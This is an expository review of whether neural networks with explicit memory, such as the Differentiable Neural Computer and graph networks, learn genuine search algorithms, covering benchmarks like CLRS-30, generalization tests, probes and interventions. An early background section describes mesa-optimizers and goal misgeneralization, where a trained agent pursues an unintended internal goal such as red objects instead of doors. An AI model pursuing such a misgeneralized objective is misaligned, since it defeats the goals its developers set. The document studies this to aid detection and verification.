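# Whether learned search over explicit memory can be inspected and verified

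## Background: search, plans and networks with a readable memory

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Some networks learn to solve problems that programmers normally give to a search algorithm, such as finding the shortest route across a map or the moves that finish a puzzle. The weights do not show how the network solves them. It may have learned something close to the textbook algorithm, or a collection of shortcuts that happen to work on the training examples, and its answers on those examples would not reveal which.

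Most networks hold their intermediate results in long lists of unlabelled numbers. A minority have a separate memory with distinct cells, which an observer can read while the network runs. Engineers added these memories to make networks more capable, by giving them a place to store variables and data structures. A readable memory might also help settle whether a network searches or relies on shortcuts. If it searches, an observer may be able to watch the search, and perhaps even prove that it is correct.

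### Plans, search and heuristics

A plan is a sequence of future actions that a system represents and intends to take. A search is a procedure that evaluates several candidate plans or paths and keeps the best. These definitions are close to those of Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, though NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, doubt that anyone yet knows how broad a definition of search should be. A heuristic is a rule that maps the present situation directly to an action, without comparing the outcomes of alternatives.

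A traveller wants to get from s to t on a map with four places, s, a, b and t. The road from s to a has length 1, s to b is 4, a to b is 2, and b to t is 1. The heuristic "take the shortest road to a place you have not visited" produces the route s, a, b, t, with a total length of 4. A search would compare that route with s, b, t, which has length 5, and return the same answer. If the road from s to b is shortened from 4 to 2, the heuristic still produces s, a, b, t at length 4, but the search finds s, b, t at length 3. One correct answer is therefore very weak evidence about the procedure that produced it, and a thousand correct answers on similar maps may not be much stronger evidence.

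A system can also have a plan without searching, as when it follows a single memorised route. A network that only reports distances on a map may search without ever acting, so it has no plan in the strict sense. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

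Whether a network has learned search or heuristics makes a practical difference. A search algorithm gets better as it evaluates more candidates, and with enough computation it works well on unfamiliar problems. Heuristics depend much more on new problems resembling old ones.

Whether a network searches also matters for safety, because a search needs a target, and nobody writes a trained network's target by hand. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. When training produces a network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Training only ensures that the mesa-objective gives good results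 on the training problems. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate reliably to the red objects, using its skill at mazes for a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that being an optimizer depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it is very good at keeping water in a bottle, because it does not search for anything.

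Part of this worry has experimental support. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents that keep their abilities in new environments but pursue the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze agents trained to reach one particular object have fairly consistent preferences between pairs of other objects, although nothing in training required them. Such behaviour does not establish that the agents search, because a bundle of heuristics might also produce it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the worry for any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, including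 models trained to predict the next word.

### A memory matrix: the Differentiable Neural Computer

Explicit memory is a distinct part of an architecture, made of separate cells or nodes that an outside observer can read. One of its two main forms is a memory matrix beside the network. The best-known example is the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), built at Google DeepMind and described in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016).

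They compare it to an ordinary computer, with the memory matrix $M$ as the RAM and the controller as the processor. The matrix has $N$ rows of $W$ numbers each, and up to 512 rows were enough for their tasks. The controller is a recurrent network, so it carries its own hidden state from one time step to the next. At each step it receives the current input and what it read from memory at the previous step, then outputs an answer and a set of signals that control reading and writing.

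The controller never simply picks a row. It sets a read weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each row, with a total of at most 1, and what comes back is the weighted sum of the rows:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

If one row has weight 0.98, the result is nearly a copy of that row. If two rows have weight 0.5 each, the result is their average, which may match nothing in the memory. The reason for this softness is training: gradient descent needs small changes in the weights of the network to cause small changes in its output, and an all-or-nothing choice of row would break that. Writing works in a similar way. With a separate set of write weights $w_i$, an erase vector $e$ and a write vector $v$, each entry changes by

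$$M_{ij} \leftarrow M_{ij}(1 - w_i e_j) + w_i v_j$$

so that a row with write weight near 0 keeps its contents.

The read weights come from two sources, content lookup and the order of writing. In content lookup, the controller emits a key $k$, and each row gets a weight in proportion to $\exp(\beta \cos(k, M_i))$, where the cosine measures how similar the row is to the key and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. A key with a blank in it can therefore retrieve the complete record. To track order, the DNC keeps a link matrix, whose entry for rows $i$ and $j$ is close to 1 if the controller wrote to row $i$ directly after row $j$. The read weights can follow these links forwards or backwards. The DNC's predecessor, the Neural Turing Machine, stored sequences in adjacent rows, so it lost the order whenever the writing jumped elsewhere. It also couldn't free rows for reuse.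 An observer can use the link matrix as a log of the order in which the entries were written.

For problems on graphs (nodes joined by edges), Graves and colleagues divided each run into phases. In the description phase, the DNC receives the edges one at a time in random order, each as a triple of start, end and label. On a map of the London Underground, a triple might be Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line. In the query phase, it receives an incomplete triple, such as Moorgate to Piccadilly Circus with no line given. It then has a planning phase of ten time steps with no input. In the answer phase, it outputs the route one triple at a time, receiving each move back as input before it makes the next. "Shortest" here means the fewest edges, so the right answer on the four-place map above would be s, b, t.

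The ten silent steps are the obvious place to look for search. During them the network receives no input and doesn't have to produce an answer, so any work on the problem must happen inside it. But the design doesn't force that work to pass through the memory matrix, where an observer could follow it. It could instead happen in the controller's hidden state, which is a list of unlabelled numbers.

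### A state on every node: graph networks

The other form of explicit memory has no separate matrix. A graph network keeps a state on each node of the graph that makes up its input, and updates the states in rounds. In a slightly simplified form of the rule that Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, give, the state $h_i$ of node $i$ changes by

$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{upd}\Big(h_i,\ \bigoplus_{j \to i} \mathrm{msg}(h_i, h_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

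Here $\mathrm{msg}$ is a small learned function that computes a message to node $i$ from its neighbour $j$, using the states of both nodes and the features $e_{ji}$ of the edge between them. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for an operation that combines messages regardless of their order, such as a sum, an average or a maximum. A second learned function, $\mathrm{upd}$, turns the old state and the combined messages into a new state. Every node uses the same two functions, so a network trained on graphs of 20 nodes can run unchanged on graphs of 100, though its answers there may be wrong.

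Compare the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a textbook method for shortest paths from the 1950s. Each node holds an estimate $d_i$ of its distance from the starting node, and in each round

$$d_i \leftarrow \min\Big(d_i,\ \min_{j \to i}\,(d_j + w_{ji})\Big)$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the length of the edge. This is the same shape. The message is $d_j + w_{ji}$, the combining operation is a minimum, and the update keeps the smaller of the old and new values. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) and He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, both set the two rules side by side, and researchers call the correspondence algorithmic alignment. The hope is that a network with this shape has only a simple function left to learn.

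The four-place map is small enough to work through by hand. At the start, s has distance 0 and every other place has distance infinity, which means no route to it is known yet.

| Round | s | a | b | t | Route behind t's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ | none |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | s, b, t |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s, a, b, t |

In round 1, only the neighbours of s get a finite value. In round 2, b has two candidates, 4 by the direct road and 1 + 2 = 3 through a, and takes the smaller. In the same round, t gets 4 + 1 = 5, because its calculation uses b's value from round 1. In round 3, t is recalculated from b's new value and drops to 3 + 1 = 4, and a fourth round would change nothing.

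These node states are the search in progress. After k rounds, each node's value is the length of the shortest route to it from s that uses at most k roads. The algorithm has considered candidate routes, evaluated them by length and kept the best, so it meets the definition of search. Someone who reads the states after round 2 can see both the provisional answer of 5 and that it is about to fall, because b already holds 3 and the last road has length 1.

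Implementations usually also store a pointer at each node to the neighbour that supplied the smallest value, so that one can trace the route backwards from t. After round 2, the pointers lead from t to b, from b to a and from a to s, which is already the final route, of length 4, but the stored distance at t is still 5. For one round, the pointers and the distance at t are inconsistent, so an observer who decodes only one of them gets a slightly wrong picture of the current best path.

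Real graph networks are also harder to read than the table. In the experiments of Veličković and colleagues, each node's state is a vector of 32 numbers, which a separate decoder has to turn into a distance and a pointer. The architecture fixes which node each state belongs to, but the meaning of the 32 numbers is learned in training.

### The contrast with transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, does not even have a known address for each stored value. It represents each piece of text as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which repeatedly add to them and move information between positions. Suppose someone types the four roads into such a model and asks for the shortest route. The letter b appears in three of the roads, and the model has no memory cell reserved for it. If the model computes a best-known distance to b at all, that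 distance might be at any of those three positions or at the end of the question, in any of dozens of layers, spread over thousands of numbers.

The visible parts of the architecture, such as neurons and layers, are also poor units for analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that representations can extend across components and even layers. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

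NicholasKees and janus point out that information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers within a single pass, so the number of successive steps has a hard limit, and the model has to learn a routine again in each place it uses it. Three rounds of Bellman-Ford would take three learned copies of the update, whereas the network of Veličković and colleagues applies one copy three times. A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps as text and reading them back. That text is readable, but Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

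### Hints, probes, interventions and circuits

Hints are the intermediate steps of a known algorithm, used as training targets for a network. For the map above, the hints would be the rows of the table, along with the pointers, and the network would have to reproduce each row in turn as well as the final answer. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) supplies hints for 30 classical algorithms, but *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) trains networks without them and gets competitive results. Hints help an examiner because they come with a decoder that reads each node's state. But the researcher chose the algorithm in advance, so finding its traces in the network is little evidence of whether networks learn to search on their own.

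A probe is a small classifier trained to read a specific quantity from a network's internal activations. To test whether the state of node b contains b's current distance, a researcher records many runs, labels each recorded state with the distance that Bellman-Ford would hold at that moment, and fits the classifier to those labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's promise and shortcomings. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that the network may not use it. A strong enough probe might also compute the quantity rather than read it from the activations. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training the same probes on the raw input for comparison.

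An intervention changes an internal activation or memory cell to test whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The four-place map gives an unusually precise prediction. If we overwrite b's value of 4 with 10 after round 1, b returns to 3 by way of a in round 2 while t briefly holds 11, and t reaches the correct 4 by round 3. If we instead overwrite b's 4 with 1, t gets 2 in round 2 and stays there, because the update only takes minima. A network that runs Bellman-Ford should recover when b's value is set too high and stay wrong when it is set too low. There is no particular reason to expect this asymmetry from a network that has merely learned to produce plausible distances. The main hazard is that an intervention can push a network into states it never meets in normal use, where odd behaviour is not evidence of how it normally works.

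A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a given computation. To find one, they draw the network as a diagram of components and connections, delete or alter connections, and keep those whose loss damages the output most. He et al. do this for single neurons, which is practical because graph networks are small. Researchers usually check a circuit by running it alone and measuring how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour. Papers often call this "faithfulness", but some use the same word for how closely a network's steps resemble a textbook algorithm, so it is safer to call the first "circuit fidelity" and the second "algorithm match". A circuit with high average fidelity can still reproduce the network's behaviour poorly on individual inputs.

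### Five grades of evidence

These tools can provide five grades of evidence that a network has learned a real search procedure, ordered roughly by how hard each is to obtain.

1. The network works on larger problems than those in its training data. This is a form of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs unlike the training data.
2. An observer can read its state. While the network runs, its memory yields the quantities that a search would need, such as provisional distances or future moves.
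3. Interventions on that state change behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.
4. Researchers have found the mechanism, and can point to the parts of the network that compute the update and show that those parts are enough.
5. Someone has proved the procedure correct for every input that meets stated conditions.

The grades measure different things, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the next. Success on larger problems is evidence against memorisation, but a heuristic that scales well could also produce it. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken internal map, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

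The theory of causation already has rules for the middle grades. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow its ladder of three rungs: what goes together with what, what happens if one changes something, and what would have happened in this very case had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify claims on a higher one. A successful probe provides evidence on the bottom rung, and an intervention provides it on the middle rung. The intervention supports only the claim that this change had this effect under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the altered cell belongs to the only mechanism, or that the effect would persist on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often report evidence from one rung in the language of another, which is easy to do when the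 memory looks as tidy as a table of distances.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes classical algorithms as having a precondition on their inputs and a postcondition on their outputs. For Bellman-Ford, the precondition is that no loop in the graph has a negative total length. The postcondition is that on a graph with $n$ nodes every distance is exact after $n - 1$ rounds, which means three rounds for the four-place map. Tests on a neural network can show that it works on certain instances, including larger ones than it trained on, but they don't prove that it works for all sizes, or even for all inputs of one size. Where a proof does exist, it may be about a program extracted from the network, in which case it covers the network only as far as the extraction was exact.

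### Interpreting, verifying and detecting

People who hope that explicit memory will make networks safer tend to conflate three tasks. Interpreting a network means describing the procedure it follows. Verifying it means showing that the procedure gives correct results on every permitted input. Detecting search or planning means determining whether a given network does either.

Interpretation, verification and detection can each succeed without the others. An accurate interpretation may reveal a faulty procedure, such as the nearest-road heuristic. A computer could verify a tiny network by checking every possible input, without helping anyone understand it. Detection may need much less than either. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational descriptions could flag worrying computation for closer inspection, whereas formal verification may require an understanding that covers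 the whole range of tasks.

The tasks also differ in how much the researcher knows at the start. In most work on graph networks, the researcher knows which algorithm the network is supposed to run, has often supplied its steps as hints, and can compare the network's states with a table like the one above. Someone worried about mesa-optimizers has a network trained for some other purpose and no list of intermediate values to check against. They also can't be sure that any search the network may perform runs over anything as convenient as the nodes of a map.

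## Step one: test the learned procedure on larger problems

The easiest way to check whether a network has learned a real procedure is to give it larger problems than it trained on. Bellman-Ford repeats the same update whether the map has ten towns or ten thousand. A network that has only learned patterns from ten-town maps will usually start making mistakes as the map grows. The test needs no access to the network's memory, so researchers can run it on any architecture. Most published evidence about learned algorithms comes from tests like this.

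The result depends heavily on the tester's choices, any of which can turn a failure into a pass. The tester decides how large the problems are, what kind of graph they use, whether to look for hard cases, how many steps the network may take, and how to score its answers.

### Size, depth and hard cases

Bellman-Ford needs more rounds on a larger graph only if the graph is also deeper, meaning that its shortest routes contain more roads. If every town is one road from s, and no detour is shorter, it has the right answer after one round, however many towns there are. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured the depth of the official Bellman-Ford test in CLRS-30, the standard benchmark for this work. The test graphs have 64 nodes, four times as many as the largest training graphs, but a depth of only 4 to 7 roads. A 16-node training graph can be up to 15 roads deep, so a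 network could pass the test without ever following a route longer than the ones it might have trained on.

Mohsenvand also ran trained networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of them 63 roads from the source. For each town, the network had to identify the previous town on the shortest route from the source. A network that carries real numbers from one step to the next got 58, 27 and 137 towns right in three training runs, and all its errors were on towns at least 27 roads from the source. A variant that keeps only the results of comparisons got all 250 right in every run, but a fixed rule added up the road lengths, so the network did not have to learn to do that.

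The type of graph matters about as much as its size. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small Erdős-Rényi graphs, which join each pair of nodes at random with a fixed probability, and tested them on three types of graph. One was the Pointer Graph Network (PGN), which had done well on earlier benchmarks. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one layer at a time, PGN got 98.9% of nodes right on Erdős-Rényi graphs with 1,600 nodes. At the same size, it got 80.6% on small-world graphs, in which most links are local and a few are long, and 40.3% on Delaunay graphs, which connect neighbouring points on a plane without any crossing edges. Part of the reason is probably that Delaunay graphs have no long-distance links, so the search has to go through many more layers than on a random graph of the same size. But the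 effect depends on the task. When PGN had to choose a maximal independent set (a set of nodes with no two adjacent, to which no further node can be added), it scored 98.6% on the largest Delaunay graphs.

Random inputs also miss rare cases. The Neural GPU is a network that applies the same update to its whole input in parallel at every step, and it learned to add long binary numbers. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that models which passed tests on random additions still failed when a carry had to travel through many digits. A little arithmetic explains how they could pass. In binary, a carry starts where both digits are 1, which has probability 1/4, and it continues through each place where exactly one digit is 1, which has probability 1/2. In a sum of two random 100-digit numbers, a carry travels through 20 further places with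 probability of about

$$80 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2^{-20} \approx \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

A test with ten thousand random sums would probably not include the hard case, which in binary is adding 1 to a long row of 1s. Someone who knows how addition works can write that case down immediately.

Bad cases are harder to find when nobody knows in advance what they look like. One option is to change the input in a way that cannot change the correct answer. For example, a tester can give every town an arbitrary number, then add to each road's length the number of the town where it starts minus the number of the town where it ends. The lengths of all routes between the same two towns then change by the same amount, so the shortest route stays the shortest. When Mohsenvand recoded inputs in ways that preserve the correct answer, the network that carries real numbers changed up to 636 of its 2,048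 answers on Bellman-Ford, while the networks based on comparisons changed none.

Another option is to train several networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. Mohsenvand did this for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another, by changing small graphs one edge at a time and keeping those on which the networks disagreed. The networks had trouble with components that have edges coming in from outside at several nodes, because small random graphs rarely contain them. Adding the collected graphs to the training data raised the official score from 90.0% to 97.1%. However, this method only finds errors that occur in small graphs, and the errors that remained at 64 nodes almost never appeared in the collected graphs.

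A network's score can depend heavily on how many steps it runs. On the 250-town map, the three runs of the network that carries real numbers had their best scores after 2, 3 and 19 steps, at 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2%. After 80 steps, they had fallen to 23.2%, 10.8% and 54.0%. A tester who used the answers to pick the best step for each run would report much higher scores than one who let the network finish. Bellman-Ford doesn't have this problem, because further rounds don't change the distances once they are right. Running a network for longer than it needs is therefore a useful test.

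### Copying and recall with a separate memory

The Neural Turing Machine, the predecessor of the DNC, did well on some tests of this kind. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors and then gave it longer ones. It copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it made a few more small errors and one large one, when it wrote a vector twice and pushed everything after it one place back. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network without a separate memory, learned to copy up to length 20 almost perfectly but degraded rapidly on longer sequences. The size of its memory eventually limited the Neural Turing Machine. The memory had 128 rows, and once they were used up, the write position wrapped around and overwrote earlier entries.

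The duplicated vector shows how a score can mislead. If the tester compares the output with the target position by position, everything after the duplication counts as wrong, although the network made only one mistake in its procedure. This score understates how well the network followed the procedure, but it is more common for a score to overstate it.

A network can also generalize along one dimension of a task but not another. In a second experiment, the network had to output a sequence a given number of times and then emit an end marker. It trained on sequences of up to 10 vectors with up to 10 repetitions. It handled longer sequences almost perfectly and could keep repeating past ten times, but it lost count. Beyond the eleventh repetition, it emitted the end marker after every copy. Graves and colleagues attribute this to the input format, which represented the number of repetitions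 as a single real number on a fixed scale. A test that varied only the length of the sequence would have missed this failure.

The lookup task generalized better to larger problems. The network was trained on lists of 2 to 6 items, where it saw one item and had to return the next. The version whose controller has no hidden state of its own was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and its average error on lists of 15 was still below one bit per list.

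Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared architectures more systematically. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of internal states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose length is proportional to the input. Delétang and colleagues found that plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on tasks above the regular level. LSTMs also managed some tasks that need a counter, but only networks with a stack or a tape generalized on the higher levels. This supports the idea that explicit memory lets networks learn some procedures that other networks do not learn, even when those other networks fit the training data perfectly. But the DNC results show that a suitable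 memory does not guarantee success.

### Ten planning steps or one per edge

The DNC takes ten silent planning steps however large the graph is. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, argue that a fixed number cannot be enough for most interesting problems. Suppose that any conventional algorithm for a problem needs at least $B(n)$ steps on inputs of size $n$. A neural network might combine several of those steps into one, for example by storing a node and its neighbours in a single row, but a row holds limited information, so each network step can replace at most some constant number $k$ of conventional steps. The network then needs at least $B(n)/k$ steps, and if $B(n)$ keeps growing with $n$, any fixed number is eventually too few.

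To test this, they trained DNCs to find shortest paths. Training began with graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and ended with graphs of 20 to 25 nodes, which had at most 75 edges and paths of 2 to 5 edges. Some networks had the usual 10 planning steps, some had a larger fixed number, and some had $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of edges in the graph. Every training graph had exactly one shortest path between the two given nodes. In the tests, any valid shortest path counted as correct.

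Shamshoum and colleagues had to address the memory limit before they could compare the networks on large graphs. The networks trained with 200 rows of memory, and accuracy dropped when the graphs reached about that many edges, as it would for any algorithm that runs out of storage. The number of rows is not part of the learned weights, so more can be added after training. But when the researchers increased the memory to 1,000 rows, accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs of every size, including small ones that the network had solved before.

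They traced the collapse to content lookup. The weights of all the rows have to add up to 1, so each additional row takes a little weight away from the right one. Suppose that the right row has a similarity of 1 to the key, all other rows have 0, and the strength $\beta$ is 8. The right row then gets

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 199} \approx 0.94 \quad\text{with 200 rows, and}\quad \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 999} \approx 0.75 \quad\text{with 1,000.}$$

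A quarter of what the controller reads is now a mixture of irrelevant rows. Dividing $\beta$ by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the weights again. In the example, $\tau = 0.65$ brings the weight of the correct row back above 0.99. The same value worked for the real networks when the memory was five times larger, and $\tau = 0.85$ worked when it was twice as large. With this change and no retraining, the network solved graphs much larger than any in its training data.

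The fixed correction somewhat reduced accuracy on small graphs, because they leave most of the enlarged memory unused. Shamshoum and colleagues therefore let the memory grow with the input. The network starts with 200 rows and $\tau = 1$, and whenever it has used more than 65% of the rows, it doubles the memory and multiplies $\tau$ by 0.85. This kept accuracy high on both small and large graphs.

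Once the memory problem was resolved, the number of planning steps made a large difference. The networks with 10 steps generalized poorly, and those with $n$ steps did better than any with a fixed number. The networks with the largest fixed number came closest, but they needed four times as much training. Those with $n$ steps needed no more training than those with 10.

The most informative experiment varied the number of planning steps after training, from 0 to 300. Networks trained with 10 steps worked only when given roughly 5 to 15. Networks trained with $n$ steps had low accuracy up to a threshold, then jumped to high accuracy and mostly stayed there, however many steps followed. Shamshoum and colleagues defined the threshold as the smallest number of steps that gives more than 90% of the best accuracy for a given graph size, and found it close to $n$, even for graphs much larger than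 those in training. These networks seem to finish their work and then hold the answer until they have to produce it, as a procedure with an end should.

Some networks with $n$ steps, trained in the same way from a different random start, generalized badly, and these were also the ones that could not hold their answer. Shamshoum and colleagues trained them a little further with a random number of extra planning steps, which made the point at which they had to answer unpredictable. Generalization improved a lot. Adding the same average number of extra steps without the randomness made little difference, so the benefit came from the unpredictability rather than the extra steps.

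One of their results does not fit well with the argument from complexity. They also trained a network with $n^2$ planning steps, but training was so slow that they had to stop after 3% of the planned training on the final set of graphs. This network was still more accurate on large graphs than the networks with fewer steps, but it reached its final answer after a nearly constant number of steps. Perhaps it learned a very efficient representation, as they suggest. Another possible explanation is that shortest paths are not much longer in larger random graphs, in which case a procedure whose running time depends on depth would hardly need more steps. The theory was also of little practical help for minimum cuts (the fewest edges whose removal splits a graph in two), where none of the networks generalized well. On a simple recall task, 10 steps were enough, as expected.

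### When the reading fails and the procedure does not

A network can fail a test on larger problems even when it has learned a general procedure. The DNC with 1,000 rows scored nearly zero, but the temperature fix showed that its weights already contained a procedure that worked on large graphs. Only the reading of the memory had gone wrong.

Attention layers, which combine many stored vectors with similar soft weights, have the same problem. Mohsenvand demonstrates it on the simple task of finding the highest-priority item in a set. One network, trained on sets of up to 16 items, compared priorities with a soft count and was right 42% of the time on sets of 4,096. It had learned the right comparisons, but the soft count obscured them. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one, without changing the weights, the network was right at least 99.96% of the time in every training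 run.

Sharper reading is not always enough, though. Other networks for the same task gave each item a learned score instead of comparing priorities directly. The scores correctly rose with priority but also contained a small offset for each class of item, worth a few thousandths of the priority range. Two priorities are rarely that close among 16 items, so training never removed the offsets. Among thousands of items, such close priorities are common, and the offsets decide the outcome. Reading these networks exactly raised their accuracy at 4,096 items only to 36.3%, because the learned procedure itself was slightly wrong.

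Errors can also build up from step to step. In depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, Mohsenvand measured the margin between the network's score for the right parent and its score for the best wrong one. The margin was about 15 at the depths seen in training, but deeper in the search it fell to between 4.4 and −0.6. A margin below zero means the answer is wrong. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, suspect that the DNC has a similar problem on long inputs, where the controller's hidden state drifts into regions it never visited in training and its behaviour becomes unpredictable. They tried to prevent this by compressing the hidden state into a fixed range and rewarding the controller for returning to states close to earlier ones. Both measures improved generalization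 on some tasks, and combining them made it possible to add memory after training. The networks that generalized often moved through their hidden states in loops, much as a program repeats the same few instructions.

If a network fails on large inputs, a tester can rerun it with sharper or exact reading before drawing conclusions about its procedure. If the network then succeeds, the procedure was sound. If it still fails, the tester can check whether its errors grow with the number of steps.

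### One wrong node in a graph

CLRS-30 takes its 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. It turns every problem into a graph, even sorting, where each item becomes a node. An example consists of the input, the hints, the correct output and the number of steps the algorithm takes. Each node can exchange messages with every other node, and a flag on each pair records whether the edge exists in the problem. This allows one architecture to run all 30 algorithms, but the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so very large tests are not feasible. The standard test graphs have 64 nodes, four times as many as the training graphs, and come from the same random generator. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does not credit CLRS-30 with out-of-distribution evaluation in its comparison of benchmarks, which seems harsh given the increase in size.

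SALSA-CLRS sends messages only along the edges of the actual graph, which makes it practical to test on graphs with 1,600 nodes, a hundred times the training size. This restriction also limits which algorithms can be included. Minder and colleagues kept four from CLRS-30: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, and spanning trees. They added two that suit a network of communicating nodes, maximal independent set and eccentricity (the distance from a node to the farthest other node).

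Both benchmarks usually report node accuracy. In breadth-first search, each node has to point to its parent, the neighbour through which the search first reached it, and node accuracy is the share of correct pointers. Graph accuracy is the share of graphs in which every pointer is correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, report the two side by side. These are their results for PGN, in per cent:

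| Nodes | Breadth-first search: nodes | Graphs | Shortest paths: nodes | Graphs | Independent set: nodes | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 89.5 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| 80 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 99.4 | 88.9 |
| 160 | 99.6 | 66.3 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| 800 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 18.0 |
| 1,600 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 5.2 |

At 1,600 nodes, PGN gets 98.5% of the pointers right in breadth-first search, but the other 1.5% amount to about 24 wrong pointers in an average graph, and no graph in the test came out entirely right. The same thing happens for shortest paths at 160 nodes. A route follows pointers one after another, so a single wrong one can leave every route without a valid path to the source, as Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*.

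If errors were independent, a node accuracy of $p$ would give a graph accuracy of $p^n$ on graphs with $n$ nodes. For breadth-first search at 160 nodes, that is $0.996^{160}$, or about 53%, but PGN's graph accuracy was 66.3%, so its errors cluster in certain graphs or training runs. They cluster much more for independent sets, where the formula gives practically no perfect graphs at 1,600 nodes, but PGN solved 5.2% of graphs perfectly. Two tasks with almost the same node accuracy can therefore have noticeably different graph accuracy, and neither measure can be reliably calculated from the other.

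Graph accuracy can also be misleading, because it falls with size even when the network's error rate per node stays the same. A network that gets one node in a thousand wrong, at any size, would solve 94% of graphs with 64 nodes and 20% of those with 1,600. A falling graph score alone therefore does not show that the procedure breaks down on larger inputs. Node accuracy measures the error rate directly. PGN's node accuracy in breadth-first search drops from 100% to 98.5%, so its error rate does rise with size. Testers should report both scores, but a claim that the network has learned the algorithm needs the graph score, because a correct procedure gets every node right.

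Many problems also have more than one right answer. A graph may contain several equally short routes, but CLRS-30 accepts only the one that follows from a fixed order of the nodes. Graph accuracy therefore understates how often solutions for breadth-first and depth-first search are valid. Schutz and colleagues instead count a solution as correct if the algorithm could have produced it under some order of the nodes.

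### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Average scores on CLRS-30 have risen a lot, and the best networks no longer need hints. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) still train on hints in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*. They train the encoder, the part of the network that turns the algorithm's current state into vectors, to keep enough information in those vectors to recover the state. In a further version, they hide some of the state and make the network fill it in from the rest.

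*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) stores its memory as a state for each ordered pair of nodes instead of for each node. To update the state of the pair (a, c), it combines the states of (a, b) and (b, c) for every possible middle node b. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of nodes, also joins two shorter routes at a middle node. FloydNet learns how to combine the pairs and how much each middle node counts, and it considers all middle nodes at once rather than in a fixed order. Mohsenvand's network also keeps its memory on pairs, but half of it works with exact counts and comparisons, and it trains on final answers alone.

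| Network | Average on CLRS-30 | Hints in training |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, baseline | 83.63% | yes |
| With reconstruction | 87.11% | yes |
| With reconstruction and hidden parts | 88.41% | yes |
| Yu and colleagues, published score | 96.64% | on 10 of 30 tasks |
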